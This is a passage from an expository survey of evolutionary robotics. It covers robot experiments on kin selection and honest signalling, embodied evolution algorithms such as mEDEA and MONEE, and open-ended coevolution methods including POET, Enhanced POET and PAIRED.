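Waibel and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of five levels of relatedness (*r*) and five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), evolving 20 populations for 500 generations under each. The proportion of items shared altruistically rose towards 100% whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and fell towards zero whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average stayed close to the starting value of one half, but separate populations drifted far apart, as expected if selection favours neither more altruism nor less.

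This was a real test of the rule because the robots violated several assumptions biologists usually make when applying it. In the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined, more than 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over 25%, whereas the usual assumption is that each mutation has only a small effect. Genes are also assumed to act independently, but in almost 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another. The rule still predicted the direction of evolution every time.

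Waibel and colleagues had still built one favourable assumption into the task, that a gift was worth the same however many other robots were also giving. This was not true of the large tokens, because a robot pushing one achieved nothing unless another joined in. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, describes the Lausanne work as quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule, but the work confirms the rule only for cases where costs and benefits simply add together.

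Biologists can rarely run such a test, because they can't set the costs and benefits of an animal's behaviour. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that there have been few empirical tests of the rule, which has led some authors to question its usefulness. Their long-term study found that helping to feed other birds' chicks lowers a bird's survival.

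The same idea explains the signals. In 2010, Mitri, Floreano and Keller repeated the food and poison task with groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness (*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*). They always selected individuals, and did 30 runs at each level. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights pointed to the food (a correlation of 0.58) and the better they foraged (0.64). When the experimenters made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging, so the benefit must have come through the signals.

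Living organisms show a similar pattern. In a 2015 selection experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, bacteria that evolved among less closely related neighbours partly lost the chemical signalling system they use to coordinate.

### Grouping and selection as means of control

In the light experiments, Floreano and colleagues never rewarded honesty or punished deception. They kept the robots, the arena and the points the same in all four conditions, and changed only which robots shared a group and whose genomes the computer copied. These changes produced robots that guided each other to food in one condition and made it harder to find in another. For an experimenter who wants cooperation, changing these two things is much simpler than writing a formula to define an honest signal.

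Cloning is the more practical way to use it. Selecting whole groups also produced useful signals among unrelated robots, but they foraged poorly even with the lights disabled, for the same reason as in the token task. Waibel and colleagues recommend groups of clones when a task does not need specialists and the amount of cooperation required is hard to determine. They did not test tasks that benefit from a division of labour, where identical genomes might be a handicap.

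The control is also limited. Cooperation lasts only as long as the conditions that favour it, as the collapse after generation 300 showed. The conditions also determined only whether the lights helped or harmed, not which code evolved. *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations of simulated robots* (2012), by Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, examined this with groups of 20 clones. These robots could produce blue and green light, and could sense food only when on top of it. Twenty populations evolved under identical conditions for 1,000 generations.

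In all 20 populations, the robots used one of the colours to mark the food. In 11 populations that was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also used the second colour to signal that there was no food where they were. The two kinds of population began to diverge within the first ten generations, depending on which useful mutations came first.

The choice of code had effects that nobody had selected for. Populations with one signal foraged better in isolation, with an average score of 0.196 compared with 0.168 for populations with two. But when Wischmann and colleagues mixed ten robots from one population with ten from another, the one-signal robots' average fell to 0.111 and the two-signal robots' only to 0.14. Comparing the populations only in isolation would therefore have favoured the ones that did worse in competition.

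It is also hard to check whether evolved signals are honest. Biologists often use the frequency of a signal as a stand-in for its honesty. In the experiment with five levels of relatedness, Mitri and colleagues found that groups of clones foraged better the more they lit up, while groups of unrelated robots foraged worse the more they did so. At the three levels in between, signal frequency and foraging performance were not significantly related. The reliability index predicted performance much more consistently, but calculating it requires knowing what each robot sees and where the food is.

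### Clones that fail to cooperate and strangers that could

Most of this evidence comes from a single research group and two closely related tasks. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, obtained the same basic result with a different task. Two simulated robots foraged in the same arena, and occasionally one got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster than it would have come free by itself, but lost foraging time by helping. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots evolved to help less often than expected by chance, because approaching a stuck robot risked a collision. Robots paired with their own clones helped about four times as often as expected by chance.

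André and Nolfi mainly wanted to find out whether unrelated robots could evolve reciprocity, in which a robot helps partners that have helped it. They gave each controller an extra input that showed how often the partner had helped. After 2,000 generations, the robots in all ten runs still hardly ever helped, and they ignored the extra input.

The controllers could reciprocate, though. André and Nolfi rewarded robots directly for helping helpful partners and penalised them for helping unhelpful ones, and an efficient reciprocator evolved within 1,500 generations. They then returned to ordinary selection on foraging and added about one copy of this robot per generation to evolving populations. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

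Unrelated robots could therefore sustain cooperation but not start it, which is a version of the bootstrap problem. The shortest route André and Nolfi found from a selfish robot to an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 mutations, and the intermediate forms did badly. Some stayed so close to their partners that they neglected to forage, and others bumped into a partner and could not get away. This difficulty is absent from many game theory models because they put reciprocity one mutation away from selfishness. Starting with robots that always helped did not solve the problem, because among unrelated robots the helping disappeared before it could become conditional.

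These results suggest that if a desirable behaviour would be stable once it was common, an experimenter may be able to breed it separately with a temporary reward and then introduce it. In André and Nolfi's runs the reciprocators kept arriving, so it is unclear whether introducing them once would have been enough.

Relatedness doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2016) tested robots that could hunt hares alone or stags together. When every robot was paired with its own clone, a population that began with hare hunters switched fully to cooperative hunting in only four of 30 runs. In two more runs, stags made up over 75% of the catch. Without relatedness, they made up less than 25%. When the population of paired clones began with random controllers, stags made up more than half of the catch in 12 of 30 runs. Cloning removes the conflict of interest between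 partners, but they still have to evolve the skill of hunting together.

### More capable robots

The robots in the token and light experiments had controllers with fewer than 15 neurons and could not recognise individuals or remember how others had behaved, which makes the role of group composition unusually simple. In the test of Hamilton's rule, Waibel and colleagues used robots that looked identical and started in random positions, so that no robot could favour its own clones. If robots could recognise their relatives, they might help only those, and the group's average relatedness would no longer be enough to predict how much they helped.

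More capable agents can also have reasons to help non-relatives. Floreano and colleagues give the example of humans, who communicate with non-relatives even when this disadvantages them, perhaps because they expect something in return or want to protect their reputation. André and Nolfi's robots had a record of their partner's behaviour and still evolved to be selfish, so memory alone is not enough for reciprocity to evolve. Reciprocity would plausibly arise more easily with richer controllers, or with ones that learn during their lifetime, but none of these experiments tested that.

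Practical results have been mixed. Floreano and Keller report that the method used in the cooperation experiments also produced controllers for a swarm of small aircraft. Guided only by signal strength, the aircraft had to find rescuers on the ground and spread out to form a radio network. But according to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020), only a fraction of the research on evolved communication is useful for robot swarms. One obstacle is that a signal and the right response to it must evolve together, because either may be useless or harmful without the other.

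*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a 2025 review, states the general principle that a swarm performs its user's task better the more closely each robot's interest matches the welfare of the group. The review extends this to robots that pass information to each other as they work. These robots can come to give up some of their own chances of survival to help the robots they share information with, even though no experimenter has sorted them into families.

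## Robots that reproduce by exchanging controllers when they meet

In all the experiments described so far, a computer outside the robots decided which of them left offspring. Even the physical predator and prey robots received each new controller by cable from a workstation. In embodied evolution, robots carry their own genomes and pass them to each other by infrared or radio while they operate, without a central computer.

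The number of robots usually stays fixed, so a genome can reproduce only by taking over a robot that another genome controlled. Genomes therefore compete for robots, and the success of each genome depends on which others control the robots nearby.

In their review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017; final version 2018) define embodied evolution by three features: no central authority selects parents, evolution continues while the robots work, and several robots evolve at once in a shared environment. They also add a mating step, which ordinary evolutionary algorithms lack. Two robots must come within range before a genome can pass between them, and whether they do depends partly on their evolving behaviour.

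### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) described the first working example in *Embodied Evolution*. They wanted to evolve controllers on real robots without waiting years for results. In an example they took from two critics of evolutionary robotics, 100 generations on a single robot would take about five years. 100 robots working in parallel would complete the same number of trials in 18 days.

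The experiment used eight robots, each 12 cm across, with bodies made from plastic food containers. An electrified floor supplied power, so the robots never had to stop to recharge. Their task was to reach a lamp in the middle of a pen measuring 130 by 200 cm. Whenever a robot reached it, a built-in routine drove the robot to a random spot at the edge of the pen, and it started again.

The controller had one input that indicated whether the left or right light sensor received more light, and one constant input. Each input connected to both motors, giving four connection strengths. Each strength was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16<sup>4</sup>, or 65,536, possible controllers.

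Each robot kept a running "energy" number between 10 and 255, which had nothing to do with its battery. Reproduction worked like this:

1. Reaching the lamp added 127 to a robot's energy.
2. At regular opportunities, a robot with energy *E* broadcast a gene with a probability of about *E*/255. The gene was one of its four connection strengths, picked at random and changed by −1, 0 or 1. Each broadcast cost one unit of energy.
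3. A robot within about 4 cm that received the gene accepted it with a probability of about 1 − *E*/255, where *E* was now its own energy. The new number then replaced its own value for that connection.

If a robot with energy 204 meets one with energy 51, the first broadcasts at 80% of its opportunities and the second accepts 80% of what it receives, so a gene passes from the stronger robot to the weaker at 64% of opportunities. In the other direction, both probabilities are 20%, so a gene passes at 4% of opportunities. Neither robot needs to measure the other's energy or even detect that the other is there.

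Energy was a rough measure of fitness. A robot kept its energy when it accepted a gene, so a poor new controller could go on broadcasting for a while with the energy the previous controller had gained by visiting the lamp.

All the connection strengths started at zero, so at first the robots did not move towards the lamp. Within 20 minutes the eight robots together were reaching it about four times a minute. By the end of the 140-minute runs, they were reaching it more often than robots with the best controller Watson and colleagues could tune by hand. The averages came from six runs of each kind, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.935 that the evolved robots were better. This is just below the usual standard of 0.95, so the result is good evidence that evolution matched the hand-tuned controller but weaker evidence that it did better.

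The evolved controllers often steered differently from the hand-designed one. The hand-designed controller swung the robot left and right towards the lamp, a fairly direct route, but the light sensors updated so slowly that a fast robot overshot. Many evolved populations settled on "looping", in which a robot always turned the same way and tightened or widened its curve according to the light. Looping robots could drive faster, which Watson and colleagues thought might explain their success. They also listed other possible reasons, such as better recovery from collisions, but did not test any of these explanations.

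The task happened to suit this kind of evolution. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben noted in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) that every robot had to come to the same lamp, so doing the task also brought robots within range of each other. Watson and colleagues had already warned that not every task would do this. A robot that strays too far from the others cannot reproduce, so pressure to stay close could interfere with a task that requires robots to spread out.

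### Evolution without a score

In 2010 Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier removed the task altogether. They wanted a method for robots in surroundings so unfamiliar that nobody could write a suitable fitness formula in advance. Every robot runs their algorithm, mEDEA, on its own:

1. The robot starts with a random genome, which sets the connection strengths of its controller.
2. For a fixed lifetime, it drives with that controller and constantly broadcasts the genome over a short range. It also stores every genome it receives.
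3. At the end of the lifetime, it deletes its own genome.
4. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly, clears the list and starts a new lifetime.
5. If it has received no genomes, it stops and waits until a passing robot supplies one.

Selection still takes place even though the choice in step 4 is random, because genomes that reach more robots leave more copies on average. Suppose every robot collects five different genomes per lifetime. A genome then has a one-in-five chance of taking over each robot it reaches, so it leaves an average of two copies if it reaches ten robots and 0.4 if it reaches two. Since every robot deletes its own genome, a genome can survive only in other robots it has reached.

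The rules for passing on genomes favour robots that meet many others and keep running long enough to do so, even though the experimenter never defines success. Meeting others can conflict with keeping running, for instance if the best place to meet other robots has no food.

### Food, meeting places and sudden change

Bredeche and Montanier tested this on 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations the robots needed no energy, and they evolved to avoid obstacles but did not explore much. The experimenters then made each robot use 400 units of energy per lifetime, with each food item supplying 100, but left the algorithm unchanged. Food also grew back more slowly when more robots were active, so a thriving population used up its own supply.

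The number of active robots dropped, then recovered quickly as the few genomes that could survive spread to the empty robots. The population died out in only three of 100 runs. The surviving robots travelled long distances and, under some conditions, drove towards food. On average, they gathered about as much energy as they used. Gathering more would not have produced more offspring, and would have left less time for meeting other robots.

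At the end of each generation, the simulation helped the recovery by refilling the energy of any robot that had run out, although that robot still had to wait for a new genome.

Because there was no fitness score, the experimenters measured progress by making genomes from different generations compete. They copied each of ten genomes into ten robots, switched off mutation, and counted how many robots each genome controlled after 100 generations of random choice. Genomes from later generations tended to control more robots. Like a master tournament, the test shows historical progress, but only in the ability to spread, which was all the experiment selected for.

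In another experiment, the robots could sense the direction and distance of an object called the "sun", which gave them no energy or other direct benefit. In most runs, they gathered around it. In the larger populations, 85% of the runs examined ended with all the robots heading for the sun. The robots had to meet to spread their genomes, and a landmark that every robot can sense makes a good meeting place, so genomes that steered towards it spread faster. In some other runs, the robots gathered on the opposite side of the arena or ignored the sun. They could settle on different conventions under the same rules, like the robots that marked either food or poison with their lights.

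Bredeche and Montanier, working with colleagues in Bristol, then ran the sun experiment on up to 20 real robots, each about 7 cm across. In one run with 19 robots, a tendency to gather at the sun emerged, disappeared after about 400 seconds, and later returned more strongly. The number of active robots fell to eight while the tendency was absent, but all 19 were active once it had returned. When someone moved the sun to the other end of the arena, the number fell to 14 and then recovered to 18 as the robots followed it.

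This showed that the algorithm could work with poor sensors and slow processors, but not that a small group of robots could sustain itself unaided. The researchers needed 21 preliminary experiments to explore the settings, and they added a procedure that restarted inactive robots, mostly in the first generations. They also imitated short-range radio by using a Wi-Fi network and a camera system that tracked the robots' positions.

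### Adding a human task

A swarm whose robots only survive and meet each other is of little use to its owner. A simple remedy is for robots to choose among the genomes they receive by score instead of at random. *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018) used a version of mEDEA in which each robot scores its energy gain relative to its neighbours, and genomes with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. In *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018), each robot broadcasts an archive of the best genomes it has tried, to keep the swarm's behaviour varied.

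Haasdijk and colleagues kept the two kinds of selection separate in their algorithm, MONEE. The surroundings determine which genomes reach a robot, and task performance determines which of those it adopts. After a lifetime of 2,000 time steps, a robot becomes an "egg", which stands still for 200 steps and collects genomes from robots that pass within range. Each genome arrives with a count of the credits its robot has earned at the task, and the egg favours those with more credits. The passing robot does not lose credits by reproducing.

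In the test, 100 simulated robots could collect red and green pucks by driving over them. Robots running MONEE collected far more pucks than robots running mEDEA, which picked them up only by accident. Both kinds transferred about 40 genomes to eggs per 1,000 steps, so the task did not reduce the spread of genomes. But this was an easy case, because a robot that drives around a lot finds more pucks and meets more eggs.

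MONEE also has a market mechanism to keep a swarm from neglecting one of several tasks. Each egg calculates an exchange rate using only the credits of the genomes it has received, and scarcer credits are worth more. If those genomes have earned 30 credits for green pucks and 10 for red ones, a red credit counts three times as much as a green one.

When robots could collect both colours of puck equally well, the market made no significant difference. Haasdijk and colleagues then slowed down robots that mixed colours. A robot that collected only one colour drove at full speed, while one that collected equal numbers of both drove at half speed. Most populations then came to collect almost only one colour without the market, but roughly equal amounts of both with it. Even when a green puck was worth 100 times as many credits as a red one, the robots spent considerable effort on red.

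The market achieved this by keeping each robot a generalist. When the experimenters made the penalty for mixing colours so strong that every robot had to specialise, most populations again neglected one colour. An owner would then want a stable mix of red specialists and green specialists, but the market did not produce one.

### Pucks that shorten a robot's life

The next experiment, in Haasdijk (2015), *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, made the task conflict with survival. The pucks were poisonous, and each one removed a fixed share of the robot's remaining lifetime, so the robot had less time to reach eggs. A robot with 1,000 steps left would have 810 after two pucks at a poison level of 10%, and 250 at 50%.

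Haasdijk tested six poison levels from 0% to 50%, with 32 runs each. In control runs, the eggs ignored the puck counts and chose at random, and the robots learned to avoid poisonous pucks. When the eggs used the puck counts, the robots kept collecting poisonous pucks. Up to a level of 20%, they collected almost as many pucks per step of active life as when the pucks were harmless. The rate fell noticeably only at 50%, and even then the robots collected many more pucks than the control robots did when pucks were harmless. The total number of pucks collected fell as the poison level rose, partly because robots with shorter lives spent more of their time as eggs.

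Haasdijk was surprised that the task was so clearly the stronger pressure, and to explain this he measured how strongly behaviour correlated with number of offspring. In the control runs, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was about 0.1. The correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher at poison levels up to 20%, and slightly higher at 50%. These figures describe different behaviours in different runs, so they are only a rough comparison of the two pressures.

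The way eggs selected parents suggests a more direct explanation. An egg drew two of its genomes at random and kept the one with more pucks. In an egg with ten genomes, the one with the most pucks has about a 20% chance of winning, double the average. A robot that collects pucks among rivals that avoid them can therefore leave more offspring than they do even if it reaches only a little over half as many eggs. Once collectors are common, a robot that avoids pucks loses almost every comparison, however many eggs it reaches.

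Selection for the experimenter's task can thus override selection for a long life, but the strength of task selection depends on details such as how many genomes an egg compares. In the earlier experiments with harmless pucks, halving the robots' lifetime increased the selection pressure from the task by orders of magnitude, according to Haasdijk and colleagues' measure.

### From small groups to swarms

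By 2018, when Bredeche and colleagues reviewed the field, it had moved from groups of fewer than ten robots to simulated swarms of 100 or more. They still judged the practical results to be of limited interest because the robots did such simple tasks, such as navigation, surveillance and foraging. Cooperation evolved easily when all the robots had similar genomes, as relatedness would predict, but division of labour needed very specific conditions.

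They also identified a problem with scoring. In every study they reviewed that had a task, each robot measured its own performance, even if the owner cared about the group's result. If every robot heads for the largest patch of food, for example, each may be acting sensibly while the group brings home less than it could. Measuring each robot's contribution exactly requires replaying events with and without that robot, which is impossible once the swarm is at work. The problem remains open, and *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) calls for research on aligning individual evolution with the swarm's goals, and for collective checks so that a local change in one robot does not make the whole group unsafe.

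Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, provide some of the mathematics the field had lacked. They extend *Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter* (2025), which treated learning robots much as physicists treat colliding gas molecules. When agents *i* and *n* meet, one copies the other's settings. The probability that *i* is the teacher is:

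*p* = ½(1 + tanh[*α*(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>n</sub>)])

*R* is each agent's reward, which the agent calculates from its memory of recent results, and *α* sets how strongly the difference in rewards affects *p*. With equal rewards, *p* is 0.5. If *α* is 1 and agent *i*'s reward is one unit higher, *p* is about 0.88. The student also copies the teacher's memory, so its estimated reward matches its new behaviour from the start. This avoids the mismatch in Watson and colleagues' robots, which kept the energy they had gained under their old controllers.

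From these rules, Jung and colleagues derive how the average behaviour and its variety change over time. One "effective reward" function determines how learning proceeds, and it can differ from the designer's reward because it also depends on how the agents move and remember. The predictions agreed well with simulations of very simple agents. The theory also requires some variety in the population, because agents that all behave alike have nothing to learn from each other. Small random mutations maintain this variety.

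However, the theory assumes that agents are spread evenly through space and do not collide. Under this theory, meeting others often also brings no advantage, since an agent with an average reward is as likely to lose its settings in a meeting as to pass them on. In mEDEA, a robot loses its genome at the end of its life anyway, so extra meetings can only help the genome spread. Systems in which robots copy each other can therefore favour quite different behaviour, depending on when a robot gives up its old controller.

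### Populations that explode or die out

In these systems, controllers competed for a fixed number of robot bodies. Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) let the number of robots vary in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*. Their simulated four-legged robots had to walk to a mating zone, where they paired up and produced new robots nearby. Each robot started with 100 units of energy, lost five per generation, lost more when it mated, and died when it ran out. A run began with 30 robots and stopped if the population reached zero or 100.

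The outcome depended on the number of mating zones:

| Mating zones | Died out | Reached 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 94% | 6% |
| 13 | 81% | 19% |
| 15 | 45% | 55% |
| 17 | 15% | 85% |

No intermediate setting produced a stable population. With about 15 zones, runs ended in either extinction or a population explosion, depending on chance.

Peterson and colleagues then made robots more likely to die in crowded places. This stabilised the population size, and 262 of 270 runs lasted the full 100 generations, but the robots became worse at walking. Peterson and colleagues attribute this to good walkers reaching the mating zones, crowding together and dying, while poor walkers stayed alone and survived. That is plausible, but mutations could also have eroded walking ability if selection for it was weak, and the researchers report no control run that separates the two explanations.

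The population stayed stable without this decline only when the computer kept the 30 robots with the highest fitness scores, which restores the central ranking that embodied evolution was meant to remove. As an alternative, Peterson and colleagues suggest limiting how often robots can reproduce, instead of killing the ones that succeed.

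## Obstacle courses that evolve together with the agents

The mating zones in Peterson and colleagues' simulation never changed in response to the robots. When terrain does change in response, the experimenter cannot reward it only for being hard, as Hillis rewarded his lists of numbers, because impassable courses would score highest. The experimenter needs another definition of a worthwhile course, and the main methods differ mostly in the definition they use.

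### Mazes and solvers that test each other

A minimal criterion is a threshold that an individual must meet to reproduce. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) applied this idea to two populations, mazes and the neural networks that steer an agent through them. A network can reproduce if it completes at least one maze in the current population, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network completes it.

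A maze that one solver completes is as eligible to reproduce as a maze that a hundred solvers complete. Difficulty therefore doesn't affect a maze's chance of reproducing unless no solver can complete it, in which case it leaves no offspring. Mutation makes some mazes more complex than their parents, and solvers that complete these mazes can reproduce too. In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained a wide range of mazes and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex, without any measure of novelty or archive of past designs.

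The choice of criterion matters, however. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023), prey could reproduce only if they were close to a predator when it died. The predators clearly adapted over the generations, but there was no evidence that the prey did. The researchers suggest this may be because the prey's criterion did not require any explicit behaviour.

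Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two limits of Brant and Stanley's method. Once a solver has completed a maze, nothing pushes it to do better, and a new maze is discarded unless some current solver can complete it immediately, even if a solver could learn to do so with a little practice. Wang and colleagues designed POET to overcome both limits.

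### How POET pairs walkers with terrain

POET maintains a list of pairs, each made up of one obstacle course and one controller. The robot is a simulated two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world, with motors at its hips and knees. Its 24 sensor readings cover the ground ahead and the walker's own posture and movement. At each time step, the walker scores:

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body tilt) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

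A fall scores −100 and ends the trial. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a total score of at least 230.

Each course has a genome, a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A run starts with flat ground and a random controller, and then repeats these steps, some of them only at set intervals:

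1. The computer improves each walker on its own course. It tests 512 slightly altered copies of the controller and shifts the controller towards the copies that scored well, much like the breeding method in Nolfi and Pagliuca's experiments.
2. It mutates courses to create new ones. Only a course whose walker scores at least 200 can be a parent.
3. It tests a copy of the parent course's walker on each new course, and keeps the course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300.
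4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's genome and the five most similar genomes among all current and past courses.
5. Starting with the most novel courses, it tries out all the current walkers and assigns a copy of the best one to each course. It then checks again that the score is between 50 and 300. If there are now too many courses, it retires the oldest.
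6. It tests every walker on every other course, both unchanged and after one round of improvement. If a visiting walker beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose a walker scores 250 on a course with narrow gaps but only 120 on a new course with wider gaps, because it falls before the end. Brant and Stanley's rule would reject the new course, since no walker can complete it yet. POET keeps it and trains a walker on it.

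The filter can admit courses that are impossible to finish. If an impassable wall stood halfway along a course, a walker that stopped safely in front of it could still score more than 50. That course would take up a place for a while but would be unlikely to reproduce, because its walker would struggle to reach 200. The walkers' current abilities therefore determine which courses survive, but only within limits that Wang and colleagues set by hand, including the three score thresholds and the kinds of obstacle.

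Step 6 lets skills spread in unexpected directions, such as from a harder course back to an easier one. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, the flat course mutated into a new one with small stumps, and a copy of this walker started training there. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, a copy of the upright walker replaced the shuffling one on the flat course. It scored 349 there after 3,000 iterations, while the shuffling walker reached only 309 when Wang and colleagues continued to train it without transfers.

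### Training directly on the hard courses

To test whether walkers could have learned the hard courses directly, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved. They used POET's optimisation method for up to 16,000 steps. The table shows the best score from five attempts on each course. POET's own walkers had scored at least 230 on every course.

| Course | Best score with direct training |
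|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep staircase | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

Most of these walkers moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle. This was a local optimum, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling, and a clumsy attempt to cross usually ends in a fall.

Wang and colleagues then tried incremental evolution, in which a new walker started on flat ground and the obstacles grew one step closer to those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. They graded the target courses by three thresholds: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide, and a roughness of at least 4.5. These were 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard "hardcore" version of the task. Incremental evolution often solved courses that met one threshold, but it fell well short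 on courses that met two or three.

Transfers appear to be essential to POET's success. POET created and solved courses that met all three thresholds in three runs with transfers, but solved no such courses in three runs without them.

The comparison with other training methods favours POET in two ways. First, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so it could not fail on them. Second, incremental evolution received only as much computing as POET had spent on the target course and its line of ancestors. This excluded POET's work on unrelated courses, even though each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that POET finds skills that direct training misses, but they do not show that it can efficiently learn a skill chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

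### Enhanced POET

POET creates courses by mutating only a few numbers, so it would eventually run out of new ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces those numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. NEAT, the method Stanley and Miikkulainen used to evolve their duelling robots, gradually grows the network, so early courses are flat or sloping and later ones can have almost any shape.

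This made novelty harder to measure, because there was no longer a short list of obstacle sizes to compare. Wang and colleagues instead compared courses by how they rank the walkers. Every current and past walker tries the course. The computer caps very high and very low scores, ranks the walkers, and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Here is a made-up example with three walkers:

| Course | Scores of A, B and C | Rescaled ranks |
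|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 280, 240, 200 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 250, 210, 160 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 60, 110, 190 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. The slope is at distance 0 from flat ground, so it does not count as new even though it looks different and lowers every score. The stumps are at distance √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from flat ground because they reverse the order of the walkers. The order could reverse if walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

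This measure works for any kind of environment, but with the original obstacles it needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce equally varied and difficult courses. A stricter transfer rule saved about 20% of the computation. A visiting walker now had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a round of improvement. The share of residents that were replaced fell from 50% to 22%, and the courses solved were no less difficult or varied. Many transfers in the original version probably resulted from lucky trials.

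Wang and colleagues also needed a way to measure progress as the tests changed. They counted the courses that, when created, were neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far in the run, and that some walker later solved. The first condition excludes courses that pose no new challenge, and the second excludes impossible ones. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly in the second half because harder courses took longer to solve. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

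The researchers then repeated the comparison with other training methods, on 15 courses from five runs. They trained walkers on each course directly, and also on a series of courses in which the ground rose from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. They tried both approaches with POET's optimisation method and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These walkers could solve courses from early in the runs, but did significantly worse than POET's on courses from the middle and end. Direct training did not solve any of the late courses.

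The number of solved courses can rise without any walker becoming better overall. When Wang and colleagues tested walkers from one run on its first 80 courses, each walker solved its own course but generally did badly on much later ones and had only limited success on earlier ones. POET had produced specialists, and its later walkers did not reliably make historical progress. The algorithm does not require a walker to remain good at old courses, whereas a hall of fame would.

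### PAIRED and the gap between two agents

POET scores a new course by how well existing walkers do on it. If they all fail, the score does not show whether the course is impossible or too hard for now. Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020 to separate these cases by adding a second agent.

Three neural networks learn together by reinforcement learning. The adversary designs a level, for instance by placing the walls, the starting point and the goal of a maze. The protagonist, the agent that the experimenters want to train, then attempts the level, and so does a second agent, the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the regret, the difference between their scores:

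regret(*θ*) = *U*<sub>θ</sub>(antagonist) − *U*<sub>θ</sub>(protagonist)

Here *θ* is the level and *U*<sub>θ</sub> is an agent's expected score on it. In decision theory, regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score on a new level, so PAIRED estimates it with the antagonist's score. The adversary and the antagonist both learn to increase this estimated regret, while the protagonist learns to reduce it.

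Suppose the adversary can choose between four levels, with these made-up scores:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Room with one wall | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Winding corridor | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary does best with the winding corridor, which at least one agent can already handle. Sealing off the goal would lower the protagonist's score the most, but it produces no regret because the antagonist fails too. Once the protagonist scores 75 in the corridor, the regret there drops to 5 and the room with one wall becomes the better choice.

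If agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, the antagonist scores highest on levels with short solutions. This pushes the adversary towards the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails, which is roughly what a good teacher would choose.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist's strategy minimizes its worst-case regret. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and the antagonist's performance gives only an imperfect estimate of regret. If neither agent has learned to solve a difficult but possible level, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible one.

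Regret can also remain high when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and an agent has time to try only one. If the antagonist always goes left and the protagonist always goes right, the adversary gains by putting the goal on the left. Once the protagonist learns to go left, the adversary and antagonist can switch to the right. The agents could cycle between the doors forever, like the hiding and running prey.

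PAIRED replaces POET's fixed score thresholds with the antagonist's performance. It also trains one protagonist to handle every level, whereas POET produces a different specialist for each course. Later methods often select from existing levels instead of building new ones. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes some that pick levels where the agent lags behind a stronger reference, and others that return to past levels that the agent can still learn from. The second approach resembles a hall of fame that stores environments instead of opponents.

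### Bodies that change along with the terrain

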